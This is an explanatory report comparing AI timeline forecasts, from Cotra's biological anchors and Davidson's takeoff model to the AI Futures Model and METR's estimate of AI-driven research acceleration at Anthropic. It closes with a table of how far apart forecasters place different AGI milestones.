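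Growth of 10.7-fold a year can't last until 2037, though. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the leading models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years and would pass $1 billion by 2027. If the cost then grew 2.5-fold a year, a single training run would cost about $40 billion in 2031 and $1.5 trillion in 2035. Spending would have to slow well before then, so the last two dates in the right-hand column are probably too early. If AI has not become transformative by the early 2030s, the choice of anchor will start to matter again.

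### The 2022 revision

Two years after finishing the report, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | | 15% |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Median | 2050 | 2040 |

Her top-ranked reason was that she no longer thought the first transformative system would have to do nearly all remote work. An AI that automated most AI research could speed up progress many times over, and its successors could soon automate the rest. Such a system could also be cheaper to train, because code gives quick feedback and a coding model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. That made short horizons more plausible.

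Cotra's ten-year shift reflected a change in her beliefs about which abilities would produce the effect that defines transformative AI, not a change in the definition. The same change of belief would not have moved her forecast for a milestone defined by ability, such as powerful AI.

She also corrected her figure for how many operations a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low. In the worked example, a tenfold correction moves the date by less than three years at the slowest growth rate. Her new forecast rises steeply until 2040 and then flattens, because she expected developers to eventually be unable to keep raising their spending so quickly.

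### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Cotra's 2020 model projects progress in hardware and algorithms from trend lines and leaves out any effect AI has on that progress. In 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, replaced the trend lines with a model in which AI gradually automates more tasks as effective compute rises. Some of those tasks are in chip design and AI research, so automating them raises effective compute faster, which leads to more automation.

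Davidson forecast when AI will be able to do all the cognitive work that people did in 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

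Suppose that doing all jobs takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20% of them. At 2.5-fold growth a year, closing that gap would take ten years. Closing it in three requires about 22-fold growth a year, so most of the increase has to come from feedback, through AI's contribution to research and the extra money that useful AI attracts.

If the compute required for full automation stays fixed and this gap widens, AI starts doing useful work with less compute, and therefore earlier. Research then starts speeding up sooner, so full automation can arrive earlier even though the transition lasts longer.

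Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates the requirement from scaling laws for language models instead of from biology. These laws predict how closely a model's text will match human text for a given amount of training. The remaining mismatch determines how much text an ideal judge would have to read to tell the two apart. If each word gives the judge 0.001 units of evidence on a logarithmic scale, the judge needs about 3,000 words to reach odds of 20 to 1, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If further training cuts the mismatch to a tenth, the judge needs about 30,000 words. *Timelines to Transformative AI* groups the Direct Approach with Cotra's report because both assume that AI will keep improving as developers scale it up.

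An AI that could write whole papers indistinguishable from a scientist's could presumably also do the thinking they require. The compute needed for this is best treated as an upper limit, since an AI could be extremely useful while still writing in a recognizable style. The method also reveals little about work that isn't written down.

GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, adds a model of the economy. The AI Futures Project notes that Davidson's model and GATE both estimate the training requirement as Cotra did and add the automation of AI research. GATE also calculates investment, whereas Cotra assumed it would follow a trend up to a ceiling. In GATE, investors weigh the output that AI could add later against what they could consume now, and building too fast raises their costs.

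This can justify enormous spending. Suppose workers worldwide earn $60 trillion a year and a $1 trillion investment would automate 5% of their work. That work is worth $3 trillion a year, so the investment could pay for itself in months if companies adopted the AI quickly. GATE projects automation and economic output over time, so a user can look up when growth would reach 30%. Cotra's definition of transformative AI describes this effect, but her model doesn't calculate it.

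| Model | What it dates | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Training a transformative AI becomes affordable | About 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | The same, with automated AI research as a likely route | About 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do all the cognitive work of 2022 | 2043 |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | AI writing matches human writing over a chosen length | Depends on the length |
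| Epoch AI's GATE, 2025 | Automation and output, year by year | Depends on the scenario |

### Which inputs proved wrong

By early 2026 forecasters had enough data to check the 2020 assumptions. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the biggest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200%, or threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates from different sources that agree with the higher rate, with the computation required for a given result halving every six to eight months. Algorithmic progress is hard to separate from other improvements, so the agreement may be partly luck, but all three estimates are far above 30%.

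Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main evidence was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They found that a 2019 program needed only 1/44 of the computation that a 2012 program had needed for the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could aim at it directly, as researchers had done with the image test.

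Both steps made the date later. In the worked example, her slower rate gives 2051, a 16-month halving time gives 2044, and threefold growth a year gives 2036. Her caution therefore accounts for about seven years of the error and the evidence for about eight. Astral Codex Ten explains that later research found much faster algorithmic progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and that image recognition had become an easy task.

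She did better on computing power. A billion dollars at her 2025 price buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3, the rate in the Epoch AI figures, it would have reached only 6 × 10²⁵ operations by then. Her assumptions look too low after 2025, when computing power in her model grows only about 1.8-fold a year. She also ignored the length of training runs, which developers have been extending.

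*Takeoff speeds update* puts newer figures into Davidson's model, with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, up from 2.5-fold in the original. It also cuts the requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ operations of effective compute to about 10³², on the grounds that existing AI could already automate about 1–10% of the tasks in AI research. With both changes, the model predicts full automation of the economy around 2030. Astral Codex Ten also gets 2030 for AGI, based on John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. The agreement adds little evidence because both estimates use the same model and Epoch AI's data.

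The current compute-based date is therefore about 2030, 20 years earlier than Cotra's original median. That is early for full economic automation, which is at least as hard as LEAP AGI, a milestone the median expert expects in 2050. The date also depends on very fast growth continuing for several more years. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* cites an earlier analysis of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until it reached 3 × 10²⁹ operations at the end of the decade. If algorithms also improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2030, that compute would be equivalent to about 2 × 10³⁴ operations with 2020 algorithms, just short of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

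Her model's forecast dates were too late, and it was overconfident in them. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now treat as typical. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, had pointed out the reason before the data came in. She had entered single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in hardware prices, when she should have entered ranges. If she had allowed even a modest chance of threefold progress a year, the model would have given much more probability to the early 2030s.

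### Whether the anchors measure anything

The most serious objection to the method is that none of the anchors measures the computation an AI needs. Engineers could not have predicted when people would build an airplane, even by measuring exactly how much energy a pigeon's muscles use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this case against Cotra's report in 2021. He thought a new approach to AI could make the calculation irrelevant, and he expected AI sooner than she did. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* renewed the objection in 2026. It argues that the training requirement is the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that Kokotajlo, who built on her model, improved it mainly by replacing the anchors with his own estimates.

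Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, replied to critics in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the weaknesses they listed and thought Cotra would too. He thought the method was useful for setting limits on the date and didn't need to identify the right year.

The report supports the upper limit fairly well. Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, in populations far larger than the search required, so engineers should be able to do it with less computation. They have already done so for narrower skills. AlphaStar learned to play a complicated strategy game using less computation than animal brains performed in a single second of evolutionary history. The earliest animals with neurons, by comparison, were probably something like tiny jellyfish. Even at the slowest growth rate in the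 worked example, the evolution anchor comes within reach in 2068.

But limits this wide can't be used to distinguish 2030 from 2050, and people widely quoted the median as if it could. The upper limit also depends on hardware continuing to get cheaper. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the whole model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running growth in what a chip can do for its price, would continue. If computation gets cheap enough, almost any anchor eventually becomes affordable. He also pointed out how thin the evidence on algorithms was, which turned out to be the more important criticism.

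Astral Codex Ten defends the model differently, pointing out that its dates barely change if you drop every anchor except the medium horizon. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the weights, but all the anchors could still be wrong. The post also treats the short-horizon anchor as refuted, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. This argument confuses the length of a task with the speed of feedback in training. Language models that learned largely by predicting the next word now complete tasks that take people hours, which is mild evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

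The new approach to AI that Yudkowsky predicted has not been needed so far, since AI has kept improving in the way Cotra expected, only faster. But her successors have largely come to agree with the critics about how to estimate the compute required. *Takeoff speeds update* bases its figure of 10³² on what current AI can do, and the AI Futures Project's latest model relies on time horizons. Forecasters who work this way still have to guess how much more compute it takes to get from an AI that does a tenth of AI research to one that does all of it. They can at least revise that guess with each new AI model, unlike an estimate of how many nematodes lived in the Cambrian.

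## Models of when AI research will be automated

Cotra and Davidson had to guess how much computing power it takes to train an AI that can do nearly everything. The AI Futures Project instead forecasts when AI will be able to do one job, AI research, by extrapolating from what AI can already do. The group brought its dates forward three times in 2026. In November, everyone who worked on its latest forecast thought that AI able to replace the world's best AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

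### From computing power to automated coding

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, represents AI research as a feedback loop. More effective compute makes an AI better at coding, which gets experiments running sooner. Experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute, so the next AI is more capable and speeds up research further. The loop is slowed because each improvement is harder to find than the last, and because experiments need chips to run on, however fast the code is written.

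The first stage of the model ends with the Automated Coder (AC). The group estimated when this would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons and guessing how long a horizon an AI would need before a company would choose the AI over its human coders. It then adjusted the trend for three factors. Investment, chip production and staff numbers may grow more slowly than before, which would slow the trend. AI's help with research would speed it up. Each doubling of the time horizon may also be easier than the one before.

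The reason for the last adjustment is that AI will presumably one day beat people at coding tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. The horizon would never become infinite by doubling at a steady rate, but it could if the doublings kept getting shorter. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many fit into 40 months. The table applies both patterns to an 80% time horizon of three hours, about what METR measured in May 2026.

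| Horizon needed for AC | Wait if every doubling takes four months | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 3 working years | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 100 working years | 5.3 years | 2.7 years |

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the AC date depends heavily on whether AC needs a horizon of one year or 100. If each doubling takes less time than the last, that choice hardly affects the date, but how fast the doubling times shrink does, and nobody has measured that. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, switched to steady doubling and changed nothing else, his AC date slipped by five years to 2034.

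METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized this dependence on one uncertain number. It argued that time horizons are too poorly defined to estimate that number reliably, and that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work would give narrower forecasts. METR's model, which treats coding and research judgment as a single skill, predicted nearly complete automation of AI research in about 2032.

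### Research taste

The AI Futures Model separates the two skills because automated coding would leave a company with more ideas than it could test. Someone would still have to decide which experiments to run on its chips and what the results mean, a skill AI researchers call "research taste". Eli Lifland, another of the model's builders, estimates that the best researcher at a leading company gets about four times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. A company whose AI had the best researcher's taste could therefore learn far more from the same chips.

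The second stage runs from AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI with the taste of the best human. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when AC arrives, if its taste improves quickly, or if automated coding speeds up research a lot despite the shortage of chips.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. What happens then depends on whether its taste improves faster than good ideas run out. Suppose better taste takes six months to double the speed-up that AI gives to research. Five doublings would take about 17 months if each took 30% less time than the last, or about 45 months if each took 20% longer.

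With Lifland's December 2025 settings, each doubling took 20% longer than the last in the median simulation, counting only improvements in taste. Each doubling was shorter than the last in 38% of simulations, and at least 30% shorter in 17%. Growth in computing power can keep progress going even when the doublings lengthen. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its simulations so that a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm, which made the fastest outcomes less likely.

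### What each milestone requires

The AI Futures Project needed more exact definitions for its simulations than ones based on an imaginary company's preferences. It imagines each AI being used in the present day, so the standard the AI must meet doesn't rise as people get better tools.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Get as much coding done by itself as the company's human coders would without AI | 5% of the company's |
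| SAR | Everything an AC can, and direct research as well as if every researcher were as skilled as the company's best | 1% of the company's for research taste, 5% for coding |
| TED-AI | Fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources | Half of the country's AI computing power has to be enough for any 10% of those jobs at once |

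AC compares AI alone with human coders alone, so a company that had reached it might still get the best results from using both. SAR covers only AI research, so an AI could reach it and still be bad at other work, such as accounting. TED-AI, or Top-Expert-Dominating AI, covers far more. The group admits that its model translates skill at AI research into skill at everything else only very roughly, so its TED-AI dates deserve less trust than its AC dates.

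### Why the first dates were late

The December model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. With every input set to its median, the older model predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to AC but somewhat harder, in January 2027, and the newer model predicted one in December 2031.

About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help with research before it could do all the coding. The older model ignored that improvements get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated the help from early AI. Changes to other settings, slower expected growth in chips and staff, and counting the chips that experiments need each added about a year.

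Kokotajlo had a strong sense that AC was no more than five years away, and he expected events to follow *AI 2027* but take a year or two longer. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly accepted the model's later dates. Lifland added more than a year to the model's date, partly to allow for a shortage of training data but mainly for unknown mistakes in the model. He had made a similar adjustment to the older model's date and was glad he had, because his later date now looked more accurate.

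### The April and August updates

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

According to the AI Futures Project, the April change came mainly from faster progress in coding. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements that showed a steeper trend, and the latest models' results were in line with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

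Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for AC from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six to nine months at the doubling times he had used. So a substantial part of his change came from a new opinion about what AC requires, rather than from measurements. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying, publicly and privately, that automated research was coming even sooner.

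By August the group no longer wanted to rely so heavily on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date AC. Their favorite uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of one means no help, so they assume that the amount above one doubles at regular intervals. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift at AC and d the doubling time, the wait is

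t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today and 20 at AC, with the amount above one doubling every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. His overall median was earlier, partly because the doubling time gets shorter in the full model.

Today's uplift is probably the least certain of these numbers. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Only this number varies in the table, and Kokotajlo's other two estimates stay the same.

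| Uplift in August 2026 | Source | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

So even a huge disagreement about how useful AI is today moves the date by less than three years if the doubling time is right, but the evidence for the doubling time is weak. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean doubling every two months. The first number is the median for a sample chosen from the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The group used longer doubling times, partly because the later survey concerned an unusually capable model.

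The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's yearly revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The group extended that relationship to the level of revenue it guessed would correspond to AC. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips the company reserves for customers, so it is a less direct measure of ability.

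The three methods gave similar dates for AC, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement counts for less because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people might have leaned toward their existing views without noticing. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's result first.

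The group also compared events with the scenario in *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. AI's contribution to research was well behind the other measures.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

That changed with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

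METR's main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes models Anthropic has not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results, comparing growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in AECI, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
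| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range with other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores, but only if METR chose the right analysis. The wider range covers other possible analyses, and its low end implies almost no acceleration. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

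Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased internal models rule that out, but they don't rule out a jump combined with faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. Anyone extrapolating this version should use this lower rate, because the jump happens only once.

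*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025, and that AI has since become the main cause. It is much less sure of the 80% figure than of the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

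Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It reported that much of this material could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. The 80% is therefore an informed guess by people who saw the data.

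Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a public document in August, it had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

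### What a doubling of progress implies

Making AI progress twice as fast is much harder than making researchers twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, though not on this assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster researchers must be to double the pace of AI progress.

Effective compute grows through better algorithms and more computing power, and researchers speed up only the progress in algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of the growth, that progress has to be three times as fast for total growth to double while computing power grows as before. If they normally supply two-thirds, it has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about METR's estimate.

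Progress in algorithms depends on both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips doesn't change, the rate of progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. Doubling the rate requires researchers to work four times as fast, and tripling it requires nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required speed-up keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates that the required speed-up is now tenfold, close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

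A tenfold speed-up of this kind is like having each researcher do ten days of work in one day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because people in large teams get in each other's way. By the same calculation, an AI that had only doubled the speed of coding could not have produced METR's result. If METR is right, AI at Anthropic was already far more useful in October than Kokotajlo's August estimate for coding suggested.

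### From METR's estimate to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues used it to update their forecast dates. They estimated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Adding or multiplying METR's figures gives about the same number, since 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 1.72 and 1.9 to the power 0.8 gives 1.67. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until five months later. Less than three months before the new estimate, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 at less than 4%.

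They then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
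| Tom Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep improving itself without more chips | Sometime in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The July and September dates differ only in whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about its inputs. The July and December dates differ in whether they assume AI gave researchers no meaningful help a year ago or as much as Anthropic's staff said. The straightforward extrapolations in the first four rows leave out any extra acceleration from AI's growing help, which is one reason their dates could be too late.

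The filtered model discards simulated futures that don't match METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up progress, and takes the median SAR date of the rest. Of every 10,000 futures simulated with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 have AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. In a typical remaining simulation, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, so it had little further to go to reach SAR. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates became later because growth was less steep in the simulations that remained.

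This is a standard way to learn from a surprise, but it works only if the model is right about how the rare, fast futures unfold. The forecasters seem to have allowed for that. Their overall forecast is that SAR will likely arrive at some point in 2027, which is less aggressive than a median of February. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so some of them still think it more likely to come later. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given SAR even odds of arriving before 2029.

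All of this assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the authors call for a pause or a much slower pace because they don't think companies are on track to make a SAR safe.

### How much the forecast depends on Anthropic

Nearly all the new evidence comes from one company. The AI Futures Project can reasonably argue that this is enough, because SAR arrives as soon as any company has it, but one company's record is easier to misread than a whole industry's. With METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 and the same 80% share, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, that is the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year (1.15 to 1.3). It would hardly justify moving the date of SAR.

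In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the faster trend. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length through trial and error. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later. Nobody credited the first change to AI doing research, so the second may have happened because Anthropic adopted the same training method later.

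METR accepts that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted its reasons for thinking that AI now matters more. The distinction affects the forecast date. In December 2025, Kokotajlo himself argued that a boost from this kind of training should fade once it uses most of a company's training compute. Help from AI should grow as AI improves. If nostalgebraist is right, the best forecast is probably close to the August one.

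Staff estimates are a further weakness. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's survey of how its staff used AI provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

The AI Futures Project answered this objection in August. If staff always overestimate the help they get by the same proportion, the growth may still be right even though the level is wrong. The exaggeration would have to keep increasing to produce a false trend. Growing excitement about AI inside the company, for example, could cause that, but it probably doesn't explain all of a rise from 1.25 to 4. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from benchmark scores rather than asking people. In November, the extrapolation of staff reports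 gave the latest date of all, so dropping it would make the forecast earlier.

Anthropic might also have had a reason to make its progress look fast. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. However, its August report had played down the acceleration. Doubling the pace of progress through AI is also a threshold under its safety policy, and companies don't usually invent evidence that they have crossed such a threshold.

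Relying on the December model is harder to defend now that its predictions have proved badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues tried different settings and changes to the model's structure to find out what had gone wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. One possible cause is the assumption that AI would help research little until it could do nearly all the coding, which had made the model's forecasts later than its predecessor's. The correction for ideas getting harder to find still looks sound, so the error may lie in the model's estimate of how useful partial automation would be.

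The paper says it was published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that any errors are very unlikely to overturn its main conclusion. The strongest support for that conclusion is that the simpler methods also point to 2027 or 2028. But those methods share a lot of evidence. The straight-line forecast of research taste is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the forecasts based on staff reports and automated tasks both use Anthropic's own figures. Still, these two Anthropic-based forecasts don't depend on METR's 1.9 or its 80%, and they put SAR in mid-2028 and late 2027 respectively. If METR's estimate is much too high, February 2027 would no longer be a sensible median, but a date before the end of 2028 still would be.

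## Comparisons that change the definition and keep the forecaster

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast dates for both the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and the harder Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). They made both forecasts on the same day from the same evidence, so the difference comes entirely from what they think each milestone requires. Several other forecasters have also dated more than one milestone at once, and their answers show roughly how many years a change of definition moves a forecast.

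### The milestones side by side

People who talk about AI "timelines" may not have the same type of event in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six types, including the development of an AI with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer matter, and human extinction. Most published dates are for abilities, but the abilities also vary a lot.

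Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, has since defined a set of milestones that are useful here because she dated several of them together. In Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter about the future of AI, she imagines removing either all the people or all the AI from one sector of the economy:

- Adequacy. Without people, AI can keep the sector going at all, however badly. Farm machines haven't reached this point. Farms would lose well over 90% of their yields without machines, but they would lose everything without people.
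- Parity. Losing the AI would slow the sector down more than losing the people would. People may still be better at many important tasks.
- Supremacy. The sector would do better without people. Chess is already like this, since a human teammate can't do better than agree with the computer.

Cotra applies these standards to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the test for Anthropic's forecast, borrows her idea of parity. His version of production parity also includes everything needed to win a war.

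In this table, a dash means that the definition sets no requirement.

| Milestone | Skill | Range of work | Physical work | Cost limit | On sale or in use | Who has to recognize it | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | About a college graduate's | Four tests | – | – | – | Metaculus | – |
| General AI | Differs by test | Four tests | Assembling a model car | – | – | Metaculus | – |
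| Powerful AI | Above Nobel Prize winners | Most fields, any remote work | Only by controlling equipment | – | – | – | – |
| LEAP AGI | 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | – | Five times human labor | On sale | Most of a panel | – |
| HLMI | Above human workers | Every task | Yes | Below human labor | – | – | – |
| FAOL | Above human workers | Every occupation | Yes | Below human labor | – | – | – |
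| AC | A company's coders | Coding | – | Share of computing power | – | – | – |
| SAR | World's best AI researchers | AI research | – | Share of computing power | – | – | – |
| TED-AI | Above top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | – | Share of computing power | – | – | – |
| AI research parity | AI matters more than people | AI research | – | – | In use | – | – |
| AI production parity | AI matters more than people | Making and running AI | Yes | – | In use | – | – |
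| Transformative AI | – | – | – | – | In practice, yes | – | Like the Industrial Revolution |

OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or kinds of job. According to Planned Obsolescence, the writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met this definition, while Cotra and many others who worry about AI risk disagreed. Because the wording is so loose, people can disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

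### Why the milestones don't form a ladder

It would be convenient to line the milestones up from easiest to hardest and read the dates as steps on the way up. This works when one milestone includes all the requirements of another. An SAR has to be able to do everything an Automated Coder (AC) can do and direct research as well, so a consistent forecaster can't give SAR the earlier median. In general, if milestone B includes milestone A, then for every year t

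P(B by t) ≤ P(A by t)

But neither LEAP AGI nor powerful AI includes the other. An AI that outperformed 92 out of 100 professionals in every desk job, and that anyone could rent for less than a person's wages, would count as LEAP AGI once the panel agreed. It wouldn't count as powerful AI, because it would be far below the level of a Nobel Prize winner. If an AI did remote work better than anyone in the world, but its developer kept it in-house because it cost 20 times as much as hiring people, it could be powerful AI but wouldn't be LEAP AGI. Anthropic's definitions don't mention price or require a sale.

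Many other pairs of definitions are like this. For example, if millions of companies used a cheap AI, it could transform the economy without outperforming top experts at anything.

A forecaster could therefore give LEAP AGI and powerful AI the same date and still regard them as very different achievements, because the extra skill that powerful AI needs might take as long to develop as getting the last few desk jobs right and bringing the price down. Nobody can convert one date into the other by adding a fixed number of years for difficulty, since either could come first. An AI company with an excellent model that it didn't want to sell could reach powerful AI first, and an industry that was good at making AI cheap and reliable could reach LEAP AGI first.

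### How far apart one forecaster puts two milestones

The last column of this table is the expected wait for the later milestone divided by the expected wait for the earlier one, with both waits measured from when the forecasters answered.

| Forecaster | Made | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Gap | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder, 2030 | TED-AI, 2031 | 1 year | 1.2 |
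| Daniel Kokotajlo | Around January 2026 | AC, late 2029 | TED-AI, December 2030 | 1 year | 1.3 |
| Eli Lifland | Around January 2026 | AC, early 2032 | TED-AI, January 2035 | 3 years | 1.5 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Early 2026 | AI research parity, early 2030 | AI production parity, mid-2032 | 2–2.5 years | 1.6 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | March 2026 | AI research parity, early 2031 | AI production parity, with war, late 2034 | 3.5–4 years | 1.7 |
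| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | Weakly general AI, September 2027 | General AI, November 2030 | 3 years | About 4 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | HLMI, 2047 | FAOL, 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |

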